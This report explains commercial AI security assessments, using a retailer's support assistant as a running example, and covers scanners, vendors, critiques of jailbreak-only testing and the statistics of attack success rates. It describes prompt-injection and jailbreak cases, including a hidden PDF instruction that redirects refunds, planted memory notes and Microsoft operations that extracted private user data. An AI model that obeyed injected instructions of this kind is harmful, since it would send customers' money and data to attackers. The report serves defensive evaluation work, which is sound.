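# Quality problems and inflated claims in commercial AI security assessments

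## What an AI security assessment is and who sells it

An AI security assessment is a paid test of whether someone can make an AI product act against the interests of its owner or its users. The typical buyer is a company that offers its customers a chatbot or an agent, which is a program in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. The assessor, which may be a firm or a software tool, attacks the product with the owner's permission and delivers the results as a report or a dashboard.

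The business is small and growing quickly. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* estimates that 111 firms active in the UK openly sell security for AI systems, up from 66 a year before, and that 32 of them do little or nothing else. Services with the same name can test very different things. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, many buyers struggle to tell a vendor that can test how a real system behaves from one that only runs a prepared list of trick prompts.

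### A support assistant and its parts

Take an online retailer whose website has a customer-support assistant. It answers questions from company documents, looks up orders and issues refunds.

The retailer's system is built around a *model*, a large language model that the retailer rents from an AI developer. The model receives text and produces text. The retailer's software puts a *system prompt* before every conversation, a set of standing instructions such as "help customers with their orders" and "refund no more than £100". *Document retrieval* supplies facts. When a customer asks about returning a kettle, the software searches the retailer's files and pastes the best-matching passages into the model's input. *Tools* let the model act. It cannot move money itself, so it writes a request, such as a refund of £30 on a given order, and ordinary software carries the request out. That software's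 *permissions* limit what a request can do. For instance, the order lookup may return only the logged-in customer's orders, and the payment system may reject a refund above the limit. Finally, a *guardrail* is a filter, usually another model, that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classes as harmful.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to produce content its rules forbid. For example, a customer of the retailer might ask for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, as part of a role-play about a worried parent. If this works, the customer gets a keylogger and the retailer has to explain an embarrassing screenshot, but no order history leaks and no money moves.

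Prompt injection is text that makes an AI application follow an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's or user's. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the chat, for example claiming that the refund limit no longer applies to this account. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves it somewhere the application will read it. Suppose the retailer's assistant can retrieve past complaints. An attacker files a complaint with a PDF that contains, in white text on a white page, an instruction to send the next refund to the attacker's card. When another customer later asks about the same product, the assistant retrieves the PDF, and the model receives the attacker's instruction together with the retailer's own. If the model follows it and the refund tool's permissions allow it, the refund goes to the attacker, who took no part in the conversation.

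Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses a similar case to illustrate a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how many tries they get. In its example, a company assistant can read and send email and see private data. Attackers who know something about the system use hidden instructions to make it send them that data.

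The damage an injection can do depends heavily on where the retailer has written its rules. An attacker may get the model to ignore a £100 limit in the system prompt, but the same limit in the payment software holds whatever the model writes. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance, covers this in *AI security testing*, which tells assessors to send forged tool requests straight to the access controls, bypassing the model, to see whether those controls work by themselves.

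People use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, classify several prompt-injection attacks as jailbreaks, while OWASP lists jailbreak attempts among the inputs for a prompt-injection test. A buyer who reads "tested for prompt injection" in a brochure therefore cannot tell whether anyone placed a poisoned document where the retrieval system could retrieve it.

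### Five services with similar names

The names of the services are looser still. Five of them have reasonably distinct meanings, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Service | What happens to the retailer's assistant | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Software checks servers, settings and components for known flaws, or sends known attacks to the chat | A listed flaw is present. A clean result covers only the flaws on the list |
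| Penetration test | People try to break in, within an agreed scope and period, and prove each weakness by exploiting it | These testers got in by these routes. Routes outside the scope remain unknown |
| Red teaming | A team adopts an attacker's goal, such as unauthorised refunds, and pursues it by any permitted route | This team, with this access, could or could not reach the goal |
| Benchmark run | Software puts a fixed set of prompts to the model and counts the failures | How the model compares with other models, or with its earlier version, on those prompts |
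| Audit | A reviewer compares documents, settings and procedures with a written standard | The retailer meets the standard or falls short of it. Resistance to attack is a separate matter |

Some sellers list these separately. One supplier's rate card for a UK government purchasing framework, *G Cloud 14* (2026), has separate lines for AI penetration testing, ordinary penetration testing, red-team engagements and security auditing. In older usage, red teaming is also broader than penetration testing. In its *Red Teaming G-Cloud Price List* (2024), Bulletproof offers to go "beyond penetration testing" and check a client's procedures and physical security as well as its computers.

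The distinctions between types of security test are less clear for AI products. CSET describes AI red teaming as an interactive process in which testers keep adjusting how they try to break a system, but adds that practice varies widely and few standards exist. Many of the red-teaming tools it surveyed simply run predetermined prompts, which is closer to running a benchmark. OWASP first uses "penetration testing" to mean conventional testing, separate from AI security testing, but later uses it for tests of an AI agent that cover the model's reasoning, its tools, the infrastructure and the messages between agents.

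Conventional security assessments still matter for AI products. The consulting firm Milliman reports that in February 2026 an autonomous AI agent took over McKinsey's internal AI platform in under two hours and exposed 46.5 million chat messages. The agent got in through SQL injection, a decades-old way of slipping commands into a database query, and penetration testers have long looked for that flaw.

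A red team's failure to get in is also weaker evidence than it may sound. CSET compares the exercise to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. Burglars with lockpicks and rope test the building, but their attempt reveals little about whether someone could persuade an employee to open the door. A bank that worries mainly about persuasion needs a different test.

### How a scanner works

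Much of this testing uses scanners, software that sends attacks to a system and automatically scores the answers. Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research examined four widely used open-source scanners as they stood in the second half of 2024 and found that all four had the same basic design.

First, an attack generator takes a prompt from a stored collection or has a second model write a new one. Garak, a scanner associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, worked mainly from stored prompts. Giskard, from a French company of the same name, could tailor its attacks to a description of the product under test. Microsoft's PyRIT could also carry out an attack over a conversation, in which the attacking model kept sending messages until it reached its goal or met a stopping rule.

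The scanner then sends the prompt to the target, which may be the bare model or the whole application. Testing only the retailer's bare model does not test the refund tool. OWASP advises assessors to test through the same interface as real traffic, so that the test includes the guardrail, and to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live product.

Next, a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. Simple judges search the answer for certain words or patterns. Others are language models with instructions on what counts as a forbidden answer. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly, and found AI judges in more than half of the evaluation tools. None explicitly provided for human scoring.

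Finally, the scanner adds up the verdicts. In the keylogger example, the generator writes the worried-parent story, the assistant replies, and the judge checks the reply for keylogging code. If the judge finds any, the scanner counts a success. Scanners usually summarize the results as an attack success rate, whose meaning depends on how many tries the scanner allowed and what it counted as a success. Many tools also log every prompt and reply. CSET notes that a user who has only the summary can do little to verify it.

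A scan of this kind can be a sensible start. Collecting known attacks from a tool or repository is the first of nine steps in OWASP's procedure for prompt injection. The second is to tailor them, for instance by trying to make a car dealer's chatbot quote a price. Later the tester plants attacks in the documents and tool outputs that the application reads, repeats the runs because a model's answers vary, and works out how bad each success would be. Judging whether the quoted price would bind the dealer, for example, takes knowledge of the business that a stored list of prompts does not contain. Agents add further difficulties. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* finds that PyRIT can automate long adversarial dialogues, scoring and logging, but is limited at tracking an agent's state and analysing behaviour over long tasks.

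### Who sells assessments, and what they offer

OWASP publishes the broadest public overview of the sellers. *Three Landscapes, One Security Shift* (Modalavalasa, 2026), a post for the vendor Straiker, describes OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026* (2026) as the foundation's first market overview devoted to red teaming. OWASP's online directory, *AI Security Landscape*, has 238 commercial and 40 open-source entries across AI security, with 39 under red teaming. Companies submit their own entries through a form, OWASP's *LLM Top 10 Solutions Landscape Submission*. OWASP reviews the entries for accuracy but says that a listing is not an endorsement. The directory is good evidence of what sellers say they offer, but it doesn't show how well they do it.

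Consultancies sell their staff's time. Razorthorn's *AI Red Teaming*, listed on the UK government's marketplace, offers consultants who design attack scenarios for the client's system and write up their findings and recommendations. IBM divides its testing service into the AI application, the platform it runs on, the pipeline that builds and deploys models, and the model itself. GRC Solutions sells both red teaming and "AI governance validation", which is closer to an audit.

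Testing platform companies sell software that repeats the attacks as the product changes. Humanbound, listed in OWASP's directory, offers continuous adversarial testing of agents and a place to manage the findings. Some specialists combine software with services. Advai, for example, offers automated stress tests and work on guardrails, and calls its testing independent.

Guardrail makers are a third group of sellers. Modalavalasa describes two Straiker products, one that attacks a client's agents and one that applies guardrails to them. *The OWASP AI Red Teaming Landscape* (Dror, 2026) presents a similar pairing at Lasso, another vendor, as a single loop of attack and defence. A later part of this report covers whether a company that sells the defence can be trusted to measure the need for it.

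Information about freelancers and very small firms is harder to find. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a survey of 50 AI security providers for its *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). Two were sole traders and another 14 had fewer than ten employees. The smaller providers typically reported only one or two AI services, most often penetration testing.

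A listing by the consultancy Nuvrix on Amazon's cloud marketplace describes a packaged two-week assessment. It begins with a call to settle which systems are in scope, and that call largely determines whether anyone tests the refund tool. Nuvrix then runs automated attacks of more than 120 types against the endpoints (the addresses at which software reaches the AI system) that the client nominates. It also scans the client's cloud account for faulty settings and maps those results to compliance standards. Its staff remove false alarms and rank the remaining findings. The client gets a report, a prioritised list of repairs, a workshop and a proposal for a continuing contract. This fixed package combines a vulnerability scan, an automated attack run and some of the material for an audit.

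OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* describes a longer process with eight phases, summarised by NeuralTrust (2026), a vendor that contributed to the manual. Testers plan the engagement, gather intelligence on the target and map every point where an outsider can influence it. Then they attack, try to make a compromise last beyond a single chat session, and measure what the compromise exposed. Scoring and repair come last, and each successful attack becomes a test that the client can rerun after every change.

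Sellers are not required to follow that sequence. DSIT found that penetration testing was the most common AI security service, but it also found a good deal of custom and experimental work, with less agreement on method than in ordinary software security. Prices also vary widely. Providers estimated what 236 AI security services cost one customer per year. They put 35% at nothing and 37% at £50,000 or more, compared with only 7% of ordinary software security services at £50,000 or more. Because these estimates come from sellers and cover training and monitoring as well as testing, they are a better guide to the range of prices in the market than to the price of an assessment. The specialist part of the market remains small by revenue. The UK government puts the combined revenue of the 32 specialists at about £69.4 million, and found that 21% of the 111 firms mention AI red teaming or penetration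 testing online.

### The four complaints

Critics of these services make four main complaints. The first is that many assessments test only what the model will say and ignore the data, tools and permissions around it, a complaint that also appears in OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*. The second is that the numbers in the reports, especially success rates, depend on how many attempts the testers make and how they judge the results, details that buyers may never see. The third is that the company reporting a weakness often also sells the fix. The fourth is that some AI security testing is an ordinary scan under a new name.

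## Jailbreak-only reports and what they leave untested

The first complaint is about jailbreak-only reports, which cover only what an assessor could make the model say. For the online retailer, such a report might list 400 prompts that drew a forbidden answer from the support assistant, with the keylogger request at the top. Critics think the retailer learns very little from it. Their argument goes like this:

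1. With enough effort, someone can jailbreak nearly any model.
2. A successful jailbreak therefore hardly separates a well-built product from a badly built one.
3. The damage usually comes from the product's access to data, its tools and its permissions.
4. An assessor who tests only what the model says has therefore not assessed the product's security.

It is hard to know how many commercial reports cover only jailbreaks, because clients have little reason to publish them. Vendors' sales pages are not enough to tell. Holistic AI, which sells automated red teaming, advertises "thousands of jailbreak attempts" and "audit-ready security reports", but it also lists poisoned retrieval documents and tool misuse among its tests. Clients choose the attack categories, so two clients could buy the same product and get reports of very different scope.

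### Earlier criticism

An early version of the complaint concerned AI developers' tests of their own models. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six publicly reported red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. They concluded that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. Of the papers, 69 covered only harms whose seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech or bomb-making instructions that anyone can look up. Another 19 covered only harms that are unacceptable in any setting, such as the release of private information, and 14 covered both.

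In the six exercises, crowdsourced testers had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to subjects on which the model failed easily. Risks that take longer to probe may have gone untested. Feffer and colleagues recommended that reports name any significant risk the testers knowingly skipped. They did not dismiss red teaming, since in all six cases it turned up harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

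The hacker conference DEF CON was blunter in its first *Hackers' Almanack*, which came out in early February 2025 and has a section called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). Sven Cattell, who leads the conference's AI Village, wrote the central text. He had already complained in a 2024 talk, whose abstract appears in the newsletter tl;dr sec, that some new "AI red teamers" were doing brand-safety work, making it harder for models to say bad things.

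In the *Almanack*, Cattell argues that the public cannot properly red-team a model until someone documents what it is supposed to do. Cattell wants a standing system for reporting flaws, like the shared catalogue ordinary software has had since 1999. Each report would have to show, with statistics, that a safeguard is too easy to break in a situation that matters. Cattell is criticizing public tests of general-purpose models, and the criticism applies only partly to paid assessments. The retailer knows what its assistant is for and can tell the assessor, who then has less excuse for testing only for slurs and keyloggers.

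*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (July 2025) describes AI red teaming as still narrowly focused on technical flaws in generative models, despite decades of security research on whole systems.

### Schulhoff's case against automated red teaming

Sander Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* applies the criticism to the companies that sell tests. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a prompt-injection competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks. His post is undated, but it was online by 21 December 2025, when *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)* in Lenny's Newsletter linked to it.

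Schulhoff's central claim is that automated red teaming always finds successful attacks. Nearly all of today's large language models use the transformer design, and none of them resists every attack. A tool that keeps generating attacks will therefore find thousands of prompts that work, whichever model the client rents. The client sees an alarming list and doesn't realise that almost any other company would have received one too. Schulhoff also thinks vendors use such lists to sell guardrails.

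He still advises companies to red-team what they deploy. He writes that they should concentrate on the layer between the model and the rest of the software, where he finds misconfigured data permissions and code that isn't isolated from other systems. In his view, only a model's developer has good reason to test the model alone.

Schulhoff has a commercial interest in this advice. He sells AI red-teaming courses that lead to a certification exam, and his team offers private red-teaming engagements and consulting. When he tells companies to hire an expert or retrain their staff, he points them to his own course. He would gain if buyers moved their money from automated tools to human specialists. But he also tells most companies in the post that jailbreaks and prompt injection pose no serious danger to them, which gives them less reason to buy red teaming. In February 2026 he corrected the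 post, adding a note that he had mischaracterised a defence called CaMeL.

The claim about automated tools is broadly right but slightly too strong. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for every system it tested. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), every leading model was vulnerable to some attacks spread over several messages. The lowest attack success rate was 7.89%, against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

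In a later test, however, two leading models withstood every attempt to jailbreak them. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) that it had tried to make four models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted everything it tried. FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on a wide range of forbidden requests, in the areas that developers guard most heavily. A retailer's assessor needs only one rude or embarrassing answer, which is far easier to get. The assumption that a jailbreak can always be found may no longer hold for the best-protected subjects, but it remains sensible for the content in a typical jailbreak-only report.

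### How much a jailbreak finding adds

Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 50% chance that its contractor built the assistant badly, with loose permissions and rules that exist only in the system prompt. Suppose also that assessors can jailbreak 99 of every 100 badly built products and 98 of every 100 well-built ones. These figures are invented for illustration.

If assessors test 100 products of each kind, they jailbreak 197 of the 200, and 99 of those 197 are badly built. The chance that a jailbroken product is badly built is therefore 99/197, or 50.3%. The retailer's estimate was 50% before the assessment, so the finding barely changes it.

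A long list of jailbreaks doesn't tell a reader much more than a single jailbreak does. If testers would also find hundreds of successful prompts in well-built products, finding 400 in one product is little evidence that it is poorly built.

A failure to jailbreak the assistant would be stronger evidence. Only three of the 200 products resist, and one of those is badly built, so the retailer's suspicion that its own is badly built would fall from 50% to 33%. But that result is rare, and the assessor might just have given up early.

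A permissions flaw is stronger evidence than a jailbreak that a product is badly built. If an assessor logged in as one customer could retrieve another customer's complaint in 40 of 100 badly built products and two of 100 well-built ones, finding this flaw would raise the probability that a product is badly built to 40/42, or 95%. The retailer's contractor set the permissions, whereas the AI developer trained the model, so two retailers that rent the same model will share most of its jailbreaks, however well or badly each has built the software around it.

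This conclusion assumes that well-built products break almost as often as bad ones. If assessors could jailbreak only 70 of 100 well-built products, a successful jailbreak would raise the probability that a product is badly built to 59%, which is still weak evidence but no longer negligible. The jailbreak rate for well-built products could move towards 70% as developers improve their defences, or if these products tend to have better guardrails.

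### Where the damage comes from

The best public evidence that the surrounding system matters comes from Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations by the company's AI red team. The paper describes each attack by the person behind it, the techniques used, the weakness that let it work and its impact. In this scheme, a jailbreak is a technique, while the theft of private data is an impact. The team recommends starting from the possible impacts and working backwards to the routes an attacker might take. A jailbreak-only report instead starts with a set of techniques and often doesn't go on to examine their impacts.

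One of the team's cases involved an AI application that processed video using an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling component. That version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. An attacker might have reached internal systems and gained extra privileges by uploading a specially made video file. The product's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Testing with jailbreak prompts would not have found this flaw, because the attack did not depend on the model's output.

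Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a flaw that other researchers found in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Both products encrypted their replies, but an eavesdropper could still learn the length of each token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. From those lengths, the researchers reconstructed the replies and inferred what users had been discussing. Fixing the flaw required changing how the products transmitted data, because the flaw was not in the model.

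More recent cases involve agents, as the McKinsey break-in did. Perplexity said it had fixed a prompt-injection weakness in Comet, its web browser with a built-in AI agent, but the weakness turned up again. Schulhoff attributes this to the product's design, saying the company could not remove the problem without removing much of what the browser does. Lenny's Newsletter also links to a November 2025 news report that attackers could trick ServiceNow's AI agents into acting against each other. An assessor who only types forbidden requests into a chat window does not test the web pages that an agent reads or the messages that agents exchange.

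These examples show that serious flaws exist outside the model, but not how often such flaws cause losses or whether they cause most losses. Microsoft's team chose its case studies to illustrate lessons, and Schulhoff wrote in his post that prompt injection and jailbreaks had not yet caused any really damaging incident. The critics, who test these systems, are therefore making a judgement when they say "usually", and nobody has backed it with a count of incidents.

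Their conclusion about security assessments needs less evidence because it follows from what security is. A report that Schneier quotes in *On AI Security* argues that security is an emergent property of a whole system and that benchmarks cannot measure it. CSET similarly notes that every red-teaming tool has a threat model built into it. For example, a tool that checks whether hidden instructions can make a company assistant email out secrets does not measure the risk that the assistant will wreck the company's infrastructure on its own. If the retailer is worried about stolen refunds, the keylogger prompts test for a different threat.

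### Two reports on the support assistant

Suppose two assessors test the retailer's assistant. One sends 5,000 prompts to the chat window and counts the forbidden answers. The other asks for two customer accounts, a copy of the payment system and permission to file complaints.

The second assessor begins with retrieval. OWASP recommends querying the search index directly, bypassing the model, with different users' credentials. If the index returns a passage that the user has no right to see, the product fails, even if the model would have declined to repeat it. The assessor also files a complaint containing a harmless marked instruction through the same form that customers use. This shows whether the document reaches the model. Testing whether the model obeys the instruction makes sense only if it does. The assessor also checks whether a complaint that the retailer deletes disappears from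 the index.

Next, the assessor sends forged refund requests straight to the payment software. The assessor then tests the assistant's stored memory, the notes it keeps from one conversation for use in another. A false note, for example that a customer has approval for larger refunds, could outlast the chat where someone planted it. Finally, the assessor looks for ordinary web flaws in the login page, the upload form and the software that reads uploaded files.

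The results might look like this:

| Part of the product | Jailbreak-only report | Wider report | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 400 of 5,000 prompts drew a forbidden answer | A smaller sample, with the harm of each answer rated | Which model to rent and whether to filter its answers |
| Retrieval permissions | Untested | One customer could retrieve another's complaint | Whether to take complaints out of the index |
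| Tool calls | Untested | The payment software refused every refund above £100 | Whether the assistant may issue refunds without a human |
| Stored memory | Untested | A false note survived into the next chat | Whether to switch memory off |
| Ordinary web flaws | Untested | The upload form used an outdated file reader | What to update before launch |

The retailer can use the jailbreak-only report to compare models, adjust a filter or prepare its press office for an embarrassing screenshot, but not to decide whether the assistant is safe to launch. The wider report identifies three faults to fix and reassures the retailer by showing that the refund limit held without relying on the model.

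The wider approach costs more, the client has to grant access, and the assessor needs people who understand search systems as well as people who know how to attack. OWASP says that many retrieval failures come from faulty configuration, such as access rules that don't carry over from the original files, and that prompt-only red teaming won't catch them. Even as a test of prompts, an assessment can be narrow despite using a large number of them. OWASP advises running single messages and long conversations separately, because a rule that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

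A typical jailbreak-only report wouldn't contain the rows marked "untested", and the retailer might not notice that they were missing. OWASP therefore wants the two sides to agree before testing starts on the minimum coverage, including which parts of the system the assessor will attack, how deeply, and with how many attacks. The final report should list every category of threat that nobody tested. OWASP treats these gaps as findings, so an unexamined route for documents would appear alongside the proven flaws. This would help even a buyer who can afford only a small test. A two-day check of the model's answers is respectable if the assessor states on the first page of the report that nobody looked at the refund tool.

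### When jailbreaks matter

For the companies that develop models, a jailbreak can be a serious security failure in itself. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response* reports that Amazon researchers jailbroke Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. The US Commerce Department imposed export controls, and the model was temporarily unavailable worldwide. Anthropic brought it back with a new filter that it says blocks that exploit more than 99% of the time. Developers are also the only ones who can change a model for everyone. If the retailer blocks keylogger requests, a determined customer can take them to another chatbot.

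Schulhoff concludes from this that a company whose chatbot has no access to data or tools needn't worry about jailbreaks. That goes too far for some products, such as a homework helper for children or a mental-health chatbot, which can do harm through words alone. OWASP judges the severity of a forbidden answer by the audience, what users have been told to expect, and how easily they could find the same material elsewhere. By that standard, the keylogger is a minor problem for the retailer, less serious than a made-up price that a court might enforce.

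Testers can also look for harmful content without using jailbreak prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish a user who tricks a system into producing harmful content from one who gets it by accident, and they consider the accidental case probably worse. Their team held long conversations with chatbots while playing users in distress, including people who had lost a loved one or spoke of harming themselves. A company that worries about what its product says to vulnerable people should pay for this kind of test, even if it has already tested the product with jailbreak prompts.

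A jailbreak can also be one step in a longer attack. In one Microsoft operation, testers got a model to adopt a scammer's goal by telling it that nobody would be harmed. They then connected the model to speech software to make a system that could talk to victims and try to defraud them. In another operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to find out which internal functions an application had. A hidden instruction then made the application write a script that called those functions, and running the script let the testers extract private user data. An assessor who stopped once the model misbehaved would have missed the most serious harm, though one who refused to test the model at all might never have found the way in.

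The effort needed to jailbreak a model is also informative, even when the fact that it can be jailbroken is not. Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A report that records only whether a model was jailbroken omits these differences. FAR.AI measures the effort in money. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while no universal jailbreak was found for the two stronger models below an estimated $14,000.

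Suppose assessors can jailbreak 60 of 100 badly built products within ten minutes, but only 20 of 100 well-built ones. A ten-minute jailbreak would then raise the retailer's suspicion that its product is badly built from the earlier 50% to 75%. Much of the difference would still come from the rented model and any guardrail around it, so the result would be more useful for choosing those than for judging the contractor's work on permissions. Davies found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, so the retailer can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to break.

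People who set security standards disagree about how much weight to give the effort an attack requires. DEF CON's *Almanack* defines the goal of AI security as making any break "expensive and short lived", which makes effort the natural thing to measure. OWASP is more sceptical, arguing that resistance to reworded attacks mostly deters people who are playing around, and that a company should expect attackers to make the effort where the possible harm is severe.

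The right view for the retailer depends on how much an attacker could gain. Someone who spends £300 developing an injection breaks even on the third £100 refund and profits from the fourth. The attack is probably not worth the effort if the payment software allows each account one refund a month, but if refunds are unlimited, even a model that takes days to manipulate offers little protection.

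## What an attack success rate measures

The second complaint concerns the attack success rate (ASR), the number that usually summarises a scan. In the jailbreak-only report on the retailer's assistant, 400 of 5,000 prompts drew a forbidden answer, a rate of 8%. Suppose the assessor had tried 100 forbidden requests 50 times each, and 80 of them had succeeded five times each. The totals would be the same, but the assessor could just as honestly report a success rate of 80%. A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell whether it is the share of prompts or of requests that succeeded.

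### Four choices behind every rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name itself misleads. It suggests the share of attacks that worked, whereas researchers usually report the share of attack goals that the attacker reached. A goal is something the attacker wants from the system, such as instructions for building a phishing site, and a tester may launch hundreds of attacks at one goal. In their account, a rate has a definite meaning only after the tester has made four choices. Each of them can move the result for the retailer's assistant without any change to the assistant:

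| Choice | An option that lowers the rate | An option that raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion: which answers count | The answer contains a working keylogger | The assistant did not refuse |
| Distribution of goals: what the attacker asks for | Requests that the retailer's rules plainly forbid | Requests that a sensible assistant might well answer |
| Conditions: the attacker's access, knowledge and resources | One message typed by a stranger | A long conversation steered by attack software |
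| Rule for combining attempts | The goal counts only if the first try works | The goal counts if any of 50 tries works |

Together the choices define a true value, which the researchers call the attack success probability. With one attempt per goal it is

α = Pr[s(L(P), P) = 1],

where P is a goal drawn at random from the chosen distribution, L(P) is the system's answer, and s equals 1 if the answer meets the success criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The percentage in a report is an estimate of α from a sample of goals.

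Comparing two rates means comparing two of these true values, and Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for doing so. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two values must be worth comparing. In their analogy, a drug trial would fail this requirement if it compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, which means that each test must measure the value it is supposed to. The prompts must be examples of the intended goals, and the judge must apply the success criterion correctly and equally well to both systems.

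A significance test resolves neither point, because it accounts only for chance variation in the sample. The requirements also apply to comparisons within a single report. Assessors often list rates by category, say 40% for hate speech and 10% for fraud, and a client may conclude that hate speech is the weak spot. Unless someone has matched the difficulty of the two sets of prompts, the hate speech prompts may have been harder for the assistant to resist than the fraud prompts, or the reverse.

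### How extra tries raise the rate

The rule for combining attempts has the largest effect that a buyer can work out on paper. Suppose an attack on one goal succeeds with probability p on each try. It fails on one try with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, it fails K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, an article from a maker of red-teaming software, works this out for an attack that succeeds 1% of the time:

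| Tries per goal (K) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 392 | 98.0% |

The attack is equally good in every row. A large budget is fine, since real attackers try again, but K should match the number of tries a real attacker could make. If the retailer suspends an account after five refused requests and new accounts are hard to open, five tries is realistic and the rate is 4.9%. If anyone can use the chat without logging in, 392 tries may be too few.

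The formula assumes that tries are independent, and often they aren't. A filter that blocks the word "keylogger" will block it on the four-hundredth try as it did on the first, but an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than the formula predicts. If the tries are independent but have different chances of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K).

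Goals also differ in difficulty, so two products with the same success rate on the first try can have very different rates after many tries. Suppose two products both show a rate of 1% on the first try, over 100 goals. In the first product, every goal has a 1% chance of success on each try. In the second, one goal always succeeds and the other 99 never do. After 392 tries, the first product's rate is about 98% and the second's is still 1%. Real products fall somewhere in between. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming as measurement, explains that the chance of success on any one goal approaches 100% exponentially, while the average over a mixed set of goals rises much more slowly because of the hardest goals.

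The ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of tries grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. One attack scrambled letters and capitals at random, and the other used a trained model to write a suffix for each request. The suffix attack did better on a single try, but the scrambling attack had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, scrambling had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the suffixes on 75%. A vendor could truthfully advertise either attack as the stronger one by choosing how many tries to report.

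Feng and colleagues also show how to estimate the rate for a more patient attacker without running the whole attack. They assume that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unbroken then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−a), where N is the number of tries and a depends on how many goals are close to impossible. If testers have measured the rate after n tries, their estimate for N tries is

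1 − (1 − rate after n tries) × (n/N)^a.

For example, if 100 tries break 60% of the goals and a is 0.3, then 1,000 tries should break about 80%. In their experiments, estimates based on 100 tries per goal missed the true rate at 1,000 tries by 1.7 percentage points on average. Putting each goal's observed success rate into the simple formula missed by 12 points, because it assumes that a goal unbroken after 100 tries will never be broken. The fitted value of a applies only to one attack, one model, one judge and one set of goals, so an assessor can't reuse a value from another client. The assessor can still tell the retailer roughly what ten times the effort would achieve, but only by keeping results for each goal rather than just the total.

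### Published rates that did not compare like with like

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined several well-known jailbreak studies and found violations of both requirements. The studies tested outdated models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so their figures don't apply to current products, but the same mistakes are still easy to make.

Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89% of the goals and an established rival on 31%, but their method had 392 tries at each goal and the rival had one. Their method kept the prompt the same and varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. It took eight answers from each of 49 settings, and a goal counted as reached if the answer that a scoring model rated highest passed the judge. The rival method spent 500 steps searching for a string of characters to add to the prompt, then got a single answer. A fairer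 test would have tried 392 of the strings found during that search.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the new method on the larger Llama 2 chat model from that study, taking 49 answers per prompt at every setting. A single answer succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every setting, so changing the settings did little to make any one answer more dangerous. The more random settings did spread the chance of success across more goals, leaving fewer with a probability of practically zero, and this raised the attack success rate when each goal got enough tries.

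This rerun also shows why the formula is unreliable in reverse. Promptfoo suggests recovering the rate per try as p ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/K), provided the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. For an ASR of 0.89 over 392 tries, that gives about 0.6%. The measured rate was around 20%, over thirty times as high, because attacks succeeded almost every time on some goals and hardly ever on others. A client who gets a best-of-392 rate can't reliably convert it and has to ask for the single-try rate.

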